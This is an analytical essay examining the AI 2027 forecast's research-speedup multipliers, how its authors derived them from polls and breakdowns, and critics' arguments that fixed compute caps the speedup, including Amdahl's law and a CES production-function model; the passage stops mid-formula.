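# Compute bottlenecks and the research speedups forecast in AI 2027

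## What AI 2027 claims about automated AI research

AI 2027 is a forecast written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of the work of building better ones, until by December 2027 they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project, working with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

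Several numerical forecasts accompany the story. One of them, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), assumes that in March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that can do any coding job as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster. Its median estimate of the time from there to superintelligence is about one year. It also estimates how long human researchers would need to make the same progress without AI help, on the same computers. The medians for the three stages of that progress add up to 118 years.

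Critics of this compression point to limited computing power. AI research depends on experiments that need computing power, but in the forecast the research workforce grows enormously while the supply of computing power stays the same.

### From an idea to the big training run

AI improves in two ways. A company can use more computing power ("compute") to train and run its models, or it can find methods that get more capability out of the compute it has. The second way is called algorithmic progress, or software progress. It includes better training data, better model designs, and entire changes of approach, such as the move from game-playing systems to large language models. AI 2027 attributes about half of current AI progress to algorithmic progress.

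Suppose a researcher has an idea for making attention, the part of a language model that relates the words of a text to one another, more efficient. Having the idea takes no compute and usually little time, but turning it into working code takes much longer. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers about their work, and all of them stressed how much time coding and debugging take. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of this kind of idea.

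In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch, most of a company's compute goes into one big training run already under way, and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with miniature runs in between to fix bugs. The better ideas go on to small runs, the best of those go on to larger ones, and the few that survive end up in the big run. The chips rarely sit idle, because one team's experiments run while another team writes code. So if the company's coders suddenly became a hundred times faster, their experiments would have to wait for chips.

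The main constraint on research therefore depends on the size of the experiment. The five researchers from leading AI companies interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said that small experiments mostly take up coding time, and that teams fix most bugs at small scale before running large experiments. Large experiments take up machine time, and a company can't always skip them, because some methods work only at large scale. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint on research in which AI does all the thinking.

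The dispute concerns both training compute, which is used for the large run that produces a model, and experiment compute, which is used to try things out beforehand. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another of the documents published with the scenario, guessed that in 2024 OpenAI devoted 40% of its compute to training runs and only 4% to research experiments, with most of the rest going to customers and to generating training data. Later figures make the 4% look low. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute that year, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final runs behind released models. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were about 23% and 12%. The categories don't match exactly, because Dean's "training runs" may include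 runs for models that are never released, and the money that didn't go to final runs also paid for synthetic data. Still, experiments probably account for a much larger share of compute spending than *Compute Forecast* assumed.

Someone also has to choose which ideas to test with the available compute and interpret the results. Skill at this is called research taste, which Kokotajlo and Lifland describe as roughly how fast a researcher learns from experiments. A researcher with better taste makes more progress with the same chips, so taste is very important to the AI 2027 forecast.

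### The progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure AI's effect on research with the "AI R&D progress multiplier", which Lifland now calls "uplift". It compares two imagined versions of the leading company, one that uses AI to speed up its algorithmic research and one that is forbidden to. Neither may add a significant amount of compute. The multiplier is the number of weeks the version without AI would need to match one week of the other's progress. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, meaning that a week of research with AI is worth a week and a half without it.

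The company without AI help may still use models in what AI 2027 calls a static role, such as generating training data or serving as the subjects of experiments, but not to design or choose experiments or write the code. Its human workforce is the one OpenBrain would have had if hiring had followed past trends, so that a company can't raise its multiplier by firing people.

The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time spent waiting for experiments to finish. In the scenario's September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any human, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, which adds up to the thinking time of some 15 million researchers. Yet algorithmic progress goes only about 50 times faster, because the company is "heavily bottlenecked on compute to run experiments". AI 2027 and its critics therefore agree that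 compute is a bottleneck, but disagree about how much it reduces the speedup.

### Four milestones

The forecast covers four levels of AI ability. For each, Kokotajlo and Lifland chose a multiplier, using informal surveys of researchers, rough breakdowns of the research process and a good deal of judgement. They also estimated the "human-only" time to the next level, which is how long the company would take to get there with the researchers and hardware it had when it reached the current level, without using its new AI for research.

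| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone: median (80% interval) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The coding work of the company's best engineer, 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), plus a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same advantages in speed and number | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 |
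| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research at a level above the best human by twice the gap between the company's best and median researchers | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The "gap" in the third row is a ratio. If the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the SIAR's is worth nine times the best researcher's.

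To get from human-only years to calendar time, divide by the multiplier. Take the step from SAR to SIAR, which humans would need 19 years to make. At a constant 25 times human speed it would take about nine months, and at 250 times about four weeks. The truth should lie in between, because the AI improves along the way, and so the simulation interpolates exponentially from the one multiplier to the other. If the multiplier rises by the same percentage with each further year's worth of human work completed, it passes 79 at the halfway mark, and the step takes

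19 × (1/25 − 1/250) ÷ ln(250/25) ≈ 0.30 years,

or about three and a half months. That matches the median the authors report. The same formula turns the 95 years of the last step into 0.16 years, also their figure. About three quarters of the time from SAR to SIAR goes on the first half of the work, so the result is more sensitive to the 25 than to the 250. A critic who wants to slow the forecast down does best to attack the multiplier at the start of a step.

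The 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, and in December 2025 the authors added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Nearly all of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about how many years the research would take humans working without AI help. The compute objection is about the speedup multipliers, which are fixed at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 in every simulation because Kokotajlo and Lifland had no time to model uncertainty about them.

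### What stays fixed

The forecast includes no new chips, so compute for training and experiments stays at the level OpenBrain had when it trained the superhuman coder. No later training run may be larger than that one. "They're just using the chips better," Lifland said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview.

This restriction exists because software feeds back on itself faster than hardware does. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately to train a better AI, whereas a better chip design has to be manufactured first. If AI progress explodes within months, it will be through software. AI 2027 also leaves out growth in compute, but says it would ideally have been included.

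The forecast assumes fixed hardware, which makes its conclusion harder to reach. In the scenario it supports, by contrast, the leading company's compute grows about 40-fold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2027, by Dean's projection, and the share going to experiments rises steeply. His figures imply that experiment compute grows more than fivefold between the first and last quarters of 2027 alone. Real companies are also spending more on compute. The research group Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

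### Where diminishing returns come in

A multiplier of 100 means that AIs make progress 100 times as fast as humans would on the same problems at the same moment. AI does not keep improving at 100 times today's pace, because the problems get harder as researchers use up the easy discoveries. In AI 2027's example, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year under human research, and then the multiplier jumps to 100. The cost then halves every 3.65 days. If humans would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten more years, the AIs run into the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

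So the multiplier already allows for scarce compute but not for scarce ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for scarce ideas in the human-only years, which is why these rise from 4 to 19 to 95. They calculated the 19 explicitly. They assumed that building an AI that matches the company's median researcher takes a total of about ten years' research at the 2025 pace, and that humans would need five more years to bring it up to the level of the best. That increases the total stock of research by half, from 10 years to 15. The step from SAR to SIAR is by definition twice as big, so the stock must grow by half twice, from 15 to 22.5 and then to 33.75, an increase of just under 19 years.

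The two ideas are easy to confuse. Lifland told AXRP that the team's original model for a separate forecast, of when the superhuman coder would arrive, confused them. It treated a multiplier of 2 as doubling the speed of progress, with no allowance for the easy discoveries running out, and so predicted the arrival too early. He argues that the takeoff forecast avoids this mistake because it uses the multiplier only to divide an estimate of how long humans would take from the same starting point.

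### The question in dispute

Alexander sets out the disagreement in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. *AI 2027* argues that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, so a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that learning to use compute more efficiently itself takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which new algorithms work. Alexander grants that the sceptics are "directionally correct", but replies that intelligence can still speed things up in many small ways when compute is constant, and that these gains compound.

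The forecast depends on whether faster, more plentiful and better labour can replace experiments that the company cannot buy, and it relies on different improvements at each step. The superhuman coder adds speed and numbers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland give it a multiplier of only 5. From the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), the multiplier rises from 25 to 250, although the AIs by definition become neither faster nor more numerous and the chips stay the same. All of that tenfold gain therefore has to come from better research.

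## How the authors arrived at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multipliers of 5 for the superhuman coder (SC) and 25 for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) separately. They multiplied up from the 25 to get 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI), so an error in the 25 would also affect the 250 and the 2,000.

### Why coding 100 times faster gives only 5

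Given the SC's advantages in speed and number, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the coding part of research would go about 100 times faster. The rest of the process would barely speed up, because experiments would take as long to run as before and people would still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next. If coding took half of a project's time, making it instantaneous would only double the pace.

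The estimate is higher than that because abundant coding labour can also save compute. The largest saving comes from letting one team at a time use most of the chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that today, if a team's share of the chips rose from 20% to 100%, it would go only about 1.5 times faster, since the chips would stand idle while its members wrote code. With SCs writing the code, the next experiment is ready soon after the last one finishes, and the team could go about five times faster. The company doesn't gain fivefold, because its other teams are waiting. It gains only to the extent that the project at the front of the queue is worth more than the average project. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate this gain at 1.5 to 3 times.

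The company could also shift towards research that needs less compute, and shrink its experiments where a smaller version would do. Building elaborate scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, takes a lot of coding but little compute. The authors guess that these changes would give a gain of 1.2 to 2 times. They guess a further factor of 1.2 to 2 from reducing waste. SCs could check every experiment for bugs before it starts, then watch it run and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. Today, even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching. They guess another factor of 1.1 to 1.5 from richer experiments, which test more variables at once or rule out more confounders. But SCs are copies of one another and may share blind spots, so the authors multiply by 0.8 to 1 for lack of diversity.

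Multiplying these ranges together gives a median of 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5, which they call "just a guess". They note that SCs might help in ways missing from the list, such as building better training environments or helping to choose experiments, and that unknown bottlenecks might slow them down.

Four of the five factors estimate how much compute the company can save with extra coding labour, so the dispute over compute already applies to the first milestone. Multiplying the factors also assumes that these savings don't overlap, but some probably do. A company that replaces large experiments with small ones saves less by stopping experiments early.

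### The breakdown that gave 417

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) chooses experiments as well as coding them. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine OpenBrain in 2027 with computing power equal to ten million of Nvidia's H100 chips. They estimate that 5% of that compute would run 200,000 copies of the AI, equivalent to 50,000 agents that each do research tasks 30 times faster than the best humans. Running more copies would take chips away from experiments, so Dean keeps about 6% of compute for running AI researchers throughout 2027, while the share for experiments rises to 35%.

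The authors first tried the same kind of breakdown as for the SC. They multiplied the SC's 5 by further gains from concentrating compute, from debugging and stopping experiments early, and from shrinking them (1.5 to 3 times each). Richer experiments contributed another 1.1 to 1.5 times. Research taste contributed two factors, 2 to 8 times for the quantity of thought behind each decision and 1.5 to 5 times for its quality. They also applied a harsher discount for lack of diversity, 0.3 to 1. The result was a multiplier of 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900.

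They reasonably set this figure aside because it "feels too high", but the 5 for the SC comes from the same method, and they have no second method to check it against. They acknowledge that the implausible SAR result is a reason to think the 5 may also be too high.

The Forethought interviews give a rough idea of how much such breakdowns overestimate the total speedup. The interviewers asked five researchers for the overall speedup from an enormous AI workforce, and also for the gains from particular causes, such as experiments without bugs or better-designed experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that the overall answers average about 5 times, while the gains from separate causes multiply to an average of about 14. Part of this gap is because most of the separate figures covered only the experimental part of a project. Even so, a similar discount would reduce the SC's 5.8 to between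 2 and 3.

### What a tenth of the compute would do

For the SAR, the authors used two other methods, both based on polls. One builds the multiplier in steps from several survey answers, and the other starts from the Forethought interviews.

| Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 185 people in an informal Twitter poll | How much faster would your research go with ten times the compute? | 26% said less than 20% faster, 37% said more than twice as fast, the rest chose something in between |
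| AI safety researchers in an informal Slack poll (6 data points) | The same question | Median 1.18 times as fast (1.01 to over 1.5) |
| The same Slack poll (6 data points) | How much slower would it go with a tenth of the compute? | Median 0.6 times the current pace (0.2 to 1) |
| 8 current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, friends of the authors | How much faster would research go if everyone in your company were as good as its best, compared with everyone being as good as its median? | Median 6.25 times, of which 3.25 times from choosing experiments |
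| 5 current or former staff of leading AI companies, interviewed for Forethought | How fast would AI progress be with 30 AI copies of each employee, each working 30 times as fast? | About 1.5 to 20 times the current pace |

The stepwise method starts with a simplified case in which a digital copy replaces each of the company's researchers and engineers. Each copy has the same abilities as the person it replaces but works 30 times faster. It does 30 days' work for every day the company's computers run, so it has a thirtieth as much compute per day of work as that person had. This turns a question about faster researchers into one about scarcer compute, which ordinary researchers can answer from experience.

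The equivalence isn't exact. A human who lost nine tenths of her chips could drop most of her experiments and run the rest at their usual speed. A researcher who thinks ten times faster keeps all her chips, but every experiment seems to her to take ten times as long. She can make up for that only when running an experiment on more chips makes it finish sooner.

The median answer in the Slack poll was that research would go at 60% of its current pace with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 40%, reasoning that safety researchers need less compute than researchers at the leading companies. Their summary table attributes the 40% to a survey, without showing that they adjusted the survey's result. The adjustment works against their conclusion, since a higher figure would have produced a larger multiplier. It also looks reasonable given how little data they had.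 One respondent, who expected no slowdown in theoretical research and a halving of pace in empirical research, supplied two of the six data points. Without the answer about theory, which has little bearing on a company training large models, the median falls to about 50%.

Next they had to get from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth. They assumed that every tenfold cut multiplies the pace by 0.4, so that a thirtyfold cut, which is about one and a half tenfold cuts on a logarithmic scale, multiplies it by

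0.4^(log 30 / log 10) ≈ 0.26.

The forecast prints this formula in a footnote but mistakenly gives the answer as 0.22. With 0.22, people who work 30 times faster make progress 30 × 0.22 ≈ 7 times faster. With the correct value, they make progress nearly 8 times faster. The error is harmless, and correcting it strengthens the forecast's case, because the final multiplier for the SAR rises from 26 to about 29.

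The choice of 40% matters much more, as recalculating the chain with other answers to the poll shows.

| Pace with a tenth of the compute | Pace with a thirtieth | Speedup from working 30 times faster | SAR multiplier at the end of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (median answer) | 47% | 14 | 52 |
| 50% (median without the answer about theory) | 36% | 11 | 40 |
| 40% (the authors' adjusted figure) | 26% | 8 | 29 |
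| 20% (lowest answer) | 9% | 3 | 10 |

The results also depend on the form of the extrapolation, a power law in which people working *s* times faster on fixed compute make progress about *s*^0.6 times faster. Working 1,000 times faster would speed up progress by a factor of 64, and working a million times faster would speed it up by a factor of about 4,000. The returns diminish but never reach a ceiling. A single poll answer can't establish that progress follows a power law, because many other curves pass through the same point, including those critics favour, which level off when compute is fixed.

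The six data points from the polls fit a constant exponent poorly, though they are too few to settle whether it varies. If a tenfold cut in compute reduces the pace to 40%, the same power law implies that a tenfold increase should raise it 2.5 times. The Slack respondents expected only 1.18 times, and most of the Twitter respondents expected less than a doubling. Even without the authors' adjustment, the Slack answers imply that losing compute slows research much more than gaining it speeds research up. So compute seems to matter more the scarcer it gets, and if that pattern continues beyond a tenfold cut, the pace with a thirtieth of the compute would be lower than the formula gives.

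Kokotajlo and Lifland were wary of going much further. After making the estimate, they remembered that AIs don't sleep or take breaks, so an AI that works 30 times faster than a person does perhaps 60 or 100 times as much work in a day. Lifland therefore wanted to raise the 7 to about 10. Kokotajlo preferred to keep it, partly because round-the-clock work is less valuable than faster thinking, and partly because extending an answer about a tenfold cut to a hundredfold cut "feels like too far".

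### From 7 to 26

The remaining steps turn these fast copies of ordinary employees into SARs. First the authors increase the number of copies 30-fold. They assume that experiment compute is the bottleneck by this stage, and estimate that the extra workers would make progress only 3 times faster (90% interval 1.5 to 6). The extra workers can design each experiment more carefully, watch it as it runs, and debate what the results mean. They can also work in areas that need few compute-intensive experiments, such as theory or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The authors arrived at the estimate of 3 by listing such uses and did not base it on a survey.

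The AIs must also be as good as the company's best researcher. The eight researchers the authors polled thought a company made up entirely of its best people would progress 6.25 times faster than one made up of median people. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected about 4. Since a real company already has some excellent staff, they assume that replacing its present mix with only its best people would give half of that gain on a logarithmic scale. That gives a speedup of 2.5, the square root of 6.25, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 5.

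That makes 7 × 3 × 2.5, or about 52. But a company of near-identical copies loses the benefit of different people spotting different mistakes, and the authors "wildly guess" that this multiplies progress by between roughly 0.25 and 0.95. This adjustment halves the total to 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

Compute limits directly reduce the speedup in the first step from 30-fold to 7-fold. In the next step, the authors allow for compute limits by judgement, counting 30 times as many workers as only a 3-fold gain. Across both steps, 900 times the labour yields about 21 times the progress, before any allowance for better researchers. Critics who say the forecast ignores compute limits are therefore wrong about this part of it.

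### The interviews that gave 24

In March 2024, the Forethought interviewers put almost the same situation to researchers and asked how long such a workforce would take to make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years. One researcher expected 3 years of progress to take 2 years and 30 years of progress to take 10. Another expected 60 years of progress in 3 years. A third thought 3 years of progress would take less than 4 months but 10 years of progress would take 3 or 4 years, and stressed how uncertain this was.

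Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the answers as a speedup of about 5, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 20. They then double it because the interviewees were estimating AI progress as a whole. About half of that progress comes from growing training compute, and extra researchers speed up only the other, algorithmic half. For total progress to go five times faster while the compute half continues at its normal pace, the algorithmic half must go nine times faster, which they round to ten. Finally, they multiply by the same 2.5 as before, because the interviewees imagined copies of ordinary employees, while SARs match the best ones. The result is 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

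The authors found it surprising that their two methods agreed so closely, at 26 and 24, and adopted 25. The agreement is weaker than it looks, partly because both methods use the 2.5 from the same eight respondents. More importantly, the interview scenario, in which 30 copies of every employee work 30 times faster, is also an intermediate stage of the stepwise method. At that stage the stepwise method gives 21 and the interviews give 10. They converge afterwards only because the authors discount the stepwise figure, but not the interview figure, for lack of diversity. The interviewees pictured copies of a whole, varied workforce, so replacing them with copies of one AI should reduce the speedup by the same factor in both cases. With the same discount, the interviews would give about 12.

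The interviewees may not represent researchers in general. The interviewers found them through their professional networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect AI progress to be fairly quick. Even in this group, one researcher argued that a backlog of experiments is already waiting for chips, so more labour would not speed up research enormously. But the question may have led the interviewees to underestimate the multiplier. They assumed that compute would keep growing in both scenarios, so humans taking ten years would benefit from ten years of new chips, while AIs finishing in two years would benefit from only two. The doubling corrects for the effect on training runs but not on experiments.

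These uncertainties would greatly affect the speed of the takeoff. The step from SAR to SIAR takes about three and a half months if the multiplier starts at 25 and rises tenfold, but more than seven months if it starts at 12. The authors' interval for the interview method runs from 5 to 112. The step takes about 18 months starting from 5 and about three and a half weeks starting from 112.

### From 25 to 250 and 2,000

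The SIAR is two steps above the company's best researcher, where one step is the gap between the median researcher and the best. To find its multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland needed to know how much one step speeds up research.

In the authors' poll of eight researchers, the full difference between an all-best and an all-median company was 6.25 times. That figure includes engineering, and an SAR has already made engineering labour abundant, so the authors used only the part due to research taste, which was 3.25 times. Two steps of that size give 3.25² ≈ 10.6, or roughly 10, and 25 × 10 = 250. Using the full 6.25 would have given a multiplier near 1,000.

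The calculation extends a pattern seen among human researchers to skill levels beyond any human's. It assumes that each further step in skill multiplies progress by the same factor, as it would if researchers' abilities followed a lognormal distribution. It also assumes that this factor stays the same when labour has grown 900-fold and compute hasn't grown at all, although the eight respondents were comparing people who work with today's balance of staff and chips.

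The authors apply no compute discount in this step. They multiply the SAR's 25 by the full value of better experiments because they think learning twice as much from one experiment is as good as running two.

The authors estimate the distance from SIAR to ASI in units of the jump from SAR to SIAR. An ASI has to surpass the best people in the whole field of AI research by a wide margin, while an SIAR is compared with people at one company. They count this difference as a bit less than one jump. An ASI must also be superhuman at every other cognitive task, for which they add half a jump because they expect much of an AI's research skill to transfer to other subjects. The total is about 1.25 jumps. Since one jump multiplies the speedup by 10, 1.25 jumps would multiply it by 10^1.25, or nearly 18, raising it from 250 to about 4,400. The authors expect returns to diminish as AI approaches the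 limits of intelligence, so they reduced the 18 to 8, and 250 × 8 gives 2,000. They describe this as a rough estimate, and the only survey that informs it is the one used for the 250.

Outside forecasters were more cautious about this part of the takeoff. The authors asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, for estimates, and three of them considered the step from SAR to SIAR, assuming an SAR arrives in 2027. Their combined forecast was that the step would take humans alone 11.5 years but would take one year in practice. This suggests an average speedup of around 12, compared with around 60 from Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians of 19 years and 0.3 years. Ratios of medians from three people are a crude measure, but the gap is wide, and the three had thought about this particular forecast.

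The multipliers also influenced the story less than their place beside it suggests. Lifland told AXRP that making the fictional takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have required a lot of rewriting. The authors used the forecast to help space the milestones, but otherwise it mainly explained their reasoning. Dean's table for the scenario gives average multipliers of 4, 10, 50 and 2,000 in the four quarters of 2027. At those rates, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December, about four months before the forecast's median date.

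### How much better than the best human?

One common objection to such large multipliers is based on Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If automation can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, the objection goes, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that this holds only if the AIs do the same research as before. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and never gets any quicker, an AI that picks experiments three times as valuable still triples the rate of progress.

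The possible speedup from better research taste depends on how much better than humans' an AI's taste could become. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that AIs at the limits of intelligence could progress at least 1,000 times faster than the top humans just by choosing better experiments.

Their argument starts with how much humans vary. According to the poll, the best researchers at a leading company have about three times the taste of its median researchers. The authors guess that those median researchers are at least three and possibly ten times better than the median AI researcher worldwide, who is far better than the average person. Ability doesn't seem to bunch up near the top, as it would if the best people were close to some maximum. They say it would be a strange coincidence if the limit lay just beyond the best person alive today.

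They guess where the limit lies using a version of Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. Applied loosely to ability, it suggests that the best possible human would exceed today's top researchers by about as much as those researchers exceed their ordinary colleagues. A thousand Earths, or a million, might contain a researcher with ten times the taste of anyone alive, who would need a tenth of the experimental resources to make the same progress. This imaginary person corresponds roughly to the SIAR. Human brains are only a small sample of possible minds. AIs could differ from them in size, structure and how they learn, and the authors think that designs much more efficient than either brains or present neural networks probably exist.

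The authors call the argument highly speculative. They compare themselves to a caveman who has walked into the sea until it got too deep and wonders how deep it is miles from shore. The scenario has the multiplier reaching 1,000,000 by 2035, but they say the story would be much the same if it levelled off at 1,000.

The gap between the best researchers and the median is the least speculative part of the argument, but it is also less secure than it appears. Besides the poll and their conversations with researchers, the authors cite differences in pay. Epoch AI estimates that superstar researchers might earn over a hundred times as much as an average AI postdoc, but calls vast superiority the "naive explanation" for gaps of this kind. Someone who directs billions of dollars of computing may be worth an enormous salary even if their judgement is only modestly better. The most successful people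 in a company may also owe part of their record to having first choice of projects and chips, an advantage that disappears when everyone is equally good. The AI Futures Project nevertheless kept the ratio of top to median researchers as an input when it rebuilt its model, as *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains.

The researchers in the Forethought interviews disagreed about how much better the choice of experiments could get. One argued that many people already choose experiments very well, and that noisy results limit further improvement because past experiments are only a limited guide to which future ones will work. Another suspected that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, so an AI workforce might find many more of the best ones.

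Both could be right about different parts of the work. Noise limits how much a researcher can learn from an experiment, and the remedy is usually to run a larger experiment or repeat it, which takes more compute. A power law leaves a lot to gain from choosing better experiments, provided that researchers can tell which ones are better without running them. The tenfold gain from SAR to SIAR requires AIs to make that judgment using only the results that the company has enough compute to collect.

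## The argument that fixed compute puts a ceiling on the speedup

The forecast relies on better research to raise the speedup multiplier from 25 to 2,000 on the same chips. Critics reply that any part of a process that stays slow limits how fast the whole can go. This objection applies to any task that AI can't speed up, but its stronger form is about compute alone.

### Amdahl's law

Steve Newman, a software engineer best known for Writely, the online word processor that became Google Docs, made the general argument in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Suppose that a fraction *f* of the work keeps its old speed while the rest goes *s* times faster. The whole then goes

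1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

times faster, and however large *s* becomes, the result stays below 1/*f*. A multiplier of 5 leaves room for 20% of the work to stay at human speed, and a multiplier of 25 leaves room for 4%. For 250 the allowance falls to 0.4%. For 2,000 it is 0.05%, or just over a minute in a 40-hour week. Newman calls a projection of 2,000 "pricing to perfection", and points out that in practice the law often starts to matter when engineers are trying to make a system just twice as fast.

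Kokotajlo and Lifland answer a simpler form of this objection by saying that better-chosen experiments raise the pace of progress even if they run no faster. That answer treats progress as one factor multiplied by another, and Newman thinks research has too many different parts for that. Companies also have to collect and clean data, design tests of what their models can do, manage training runs and check safety, and he expects the list to grow. Choosing experiments well does little to speed up data cleaning. He also expects AIs to become skilled at coding experiments well before they develop good judgement about them. Lifland replied in the comments that he had been answering a cruder objection, which ignored multiplier effects and the option of shifting to different work. The forecast expects synthetic data to ease the bottleneck in data from humans.

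One commenter suggested that Amdahl's law might even work in the AIs' favour, because human research presumably has slow steps of its own and an AI might happen to be very good at exactly those. Newman replied with an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives hardly any help with the remaining ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can go at most 100 times faster.

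Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the forecast's definitions rule this case out. Even if a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is only as good as a person at Newman's ten activities, and extra copies don't help, it still does them 30 times faster, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. An AI that capable may be very hard to build, but the forecast accounts for that difficulty in the human-only years, so it isn't a reason to lower the multiplier.

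Greenblatt's larger complaint was that Newman had hardly mentioned compute. He asked Newman to imagine a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all working 1,000 times faster than normal, in a version of pure mathematics that gets no benefit from computers. Greenblatt would expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster. Mathematical research also has many different parts, and Newman's arguments apply to it just as well as to AI research. If they don't rule out such a speedup in mathematics, they don't rule it out in AI research either. An argument against a 1,000-fold speedup in AI research has to show that the AIs would run short of compute and couldn't find a way around the shortage.

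Greenblatt thinks the forecast's multipliers are too high, and would put the one for the superhuman coder at about 3 instead of 5.

Newman accepted most of this. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he withdrew his expectation that the law would limit progress once an AI had reached each milestone. He thought he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach, because they demanded more than he had realised. He still found speedups of 25, 250 and 2,000 times hard to believe with "relatively static supplies of compute", data and human experts, though he had no strong evidence and acknowledged that his intuition could be wrong.

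I think Greenblatt is right about where this leaves the objection. Even if an AI is defined as fast and good at every task a researcher does, an experiment that needs 1,000 chips for a week won't finish sooner just because the researcher waiting for it thinks faster.

### A formula for scarce compute

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, wrote in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) that current progress is "too correlated with increased compute" for AI research to become a self-sustaining loop. He also doubted that companies so short of chips would give billions of dollars' worth of them to AI researchers, when most of that compute goes to fairly predictable gains for the next model. Greenblatt replied that AI researchers would save more compute than they used. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance already falls by a factor of 9 to 40 a year,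 and AI researchers could make it fall much faster. This is true only if they make rapid progress, which is the point in dispute. But Lambert's correlation doesn't settle the dispute either, because the number of human researchers has grown along with the compute.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes the more extreme claim that a company should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's, because compute is what holds research back. This overlooks the time that researchers spend on coding, but it shows how little a bigger workforce helps if compute is the only constraint.

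Most people's views lie somewhere between this and the belief that labour can replace compute without limit. To say exactly where, both sides use a formula from economics, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Economists normally use it to predict output from labour and machinery. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research. Davidson ends up rejecting the objection, but he sets it out more fully than the critics do. The formula is

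*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of algorithmic progress, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour, each measured as a multiple of today's level, so all three equal 1 today. The weight α is set so that, starting from today's levels, 1% more compute raises the pace by α%.

The other parameter, ρ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes, so each extra unit of labour makes up for a fixed amount of missing compute. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes a power law called the Cobb-Douglas function. Each doubling of labour then raises the pace of progress by the same percentage, so the pace has no upper limit, but each further increase takes more labour. When ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements, and each adds less and less without more of the other.

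A negative ρ also produces a ceiling. Hold compute at today's level, so that *K* is 1, and let labour grow. A growing number raised to a negative power shrinks towards zero, so the labour term disappears and only compute's term is left:

*Y* → α^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, ten times the labour makes progress 2.8 times faster, 1,000 times the labour makes it about 10 times faster, and a million times makes it about 24 times faster. No amount of labour makes it more than 32 times faster. The economists Jones and Tonetti describe this kind of production as constrained by its weakest links, because output is still limited by the scarce input even if every other input is infinite.

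Amdahl's law is a special case. When ρ is −1 and compute is fixed, the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 ÷ (α + (1 − α)/*L*)

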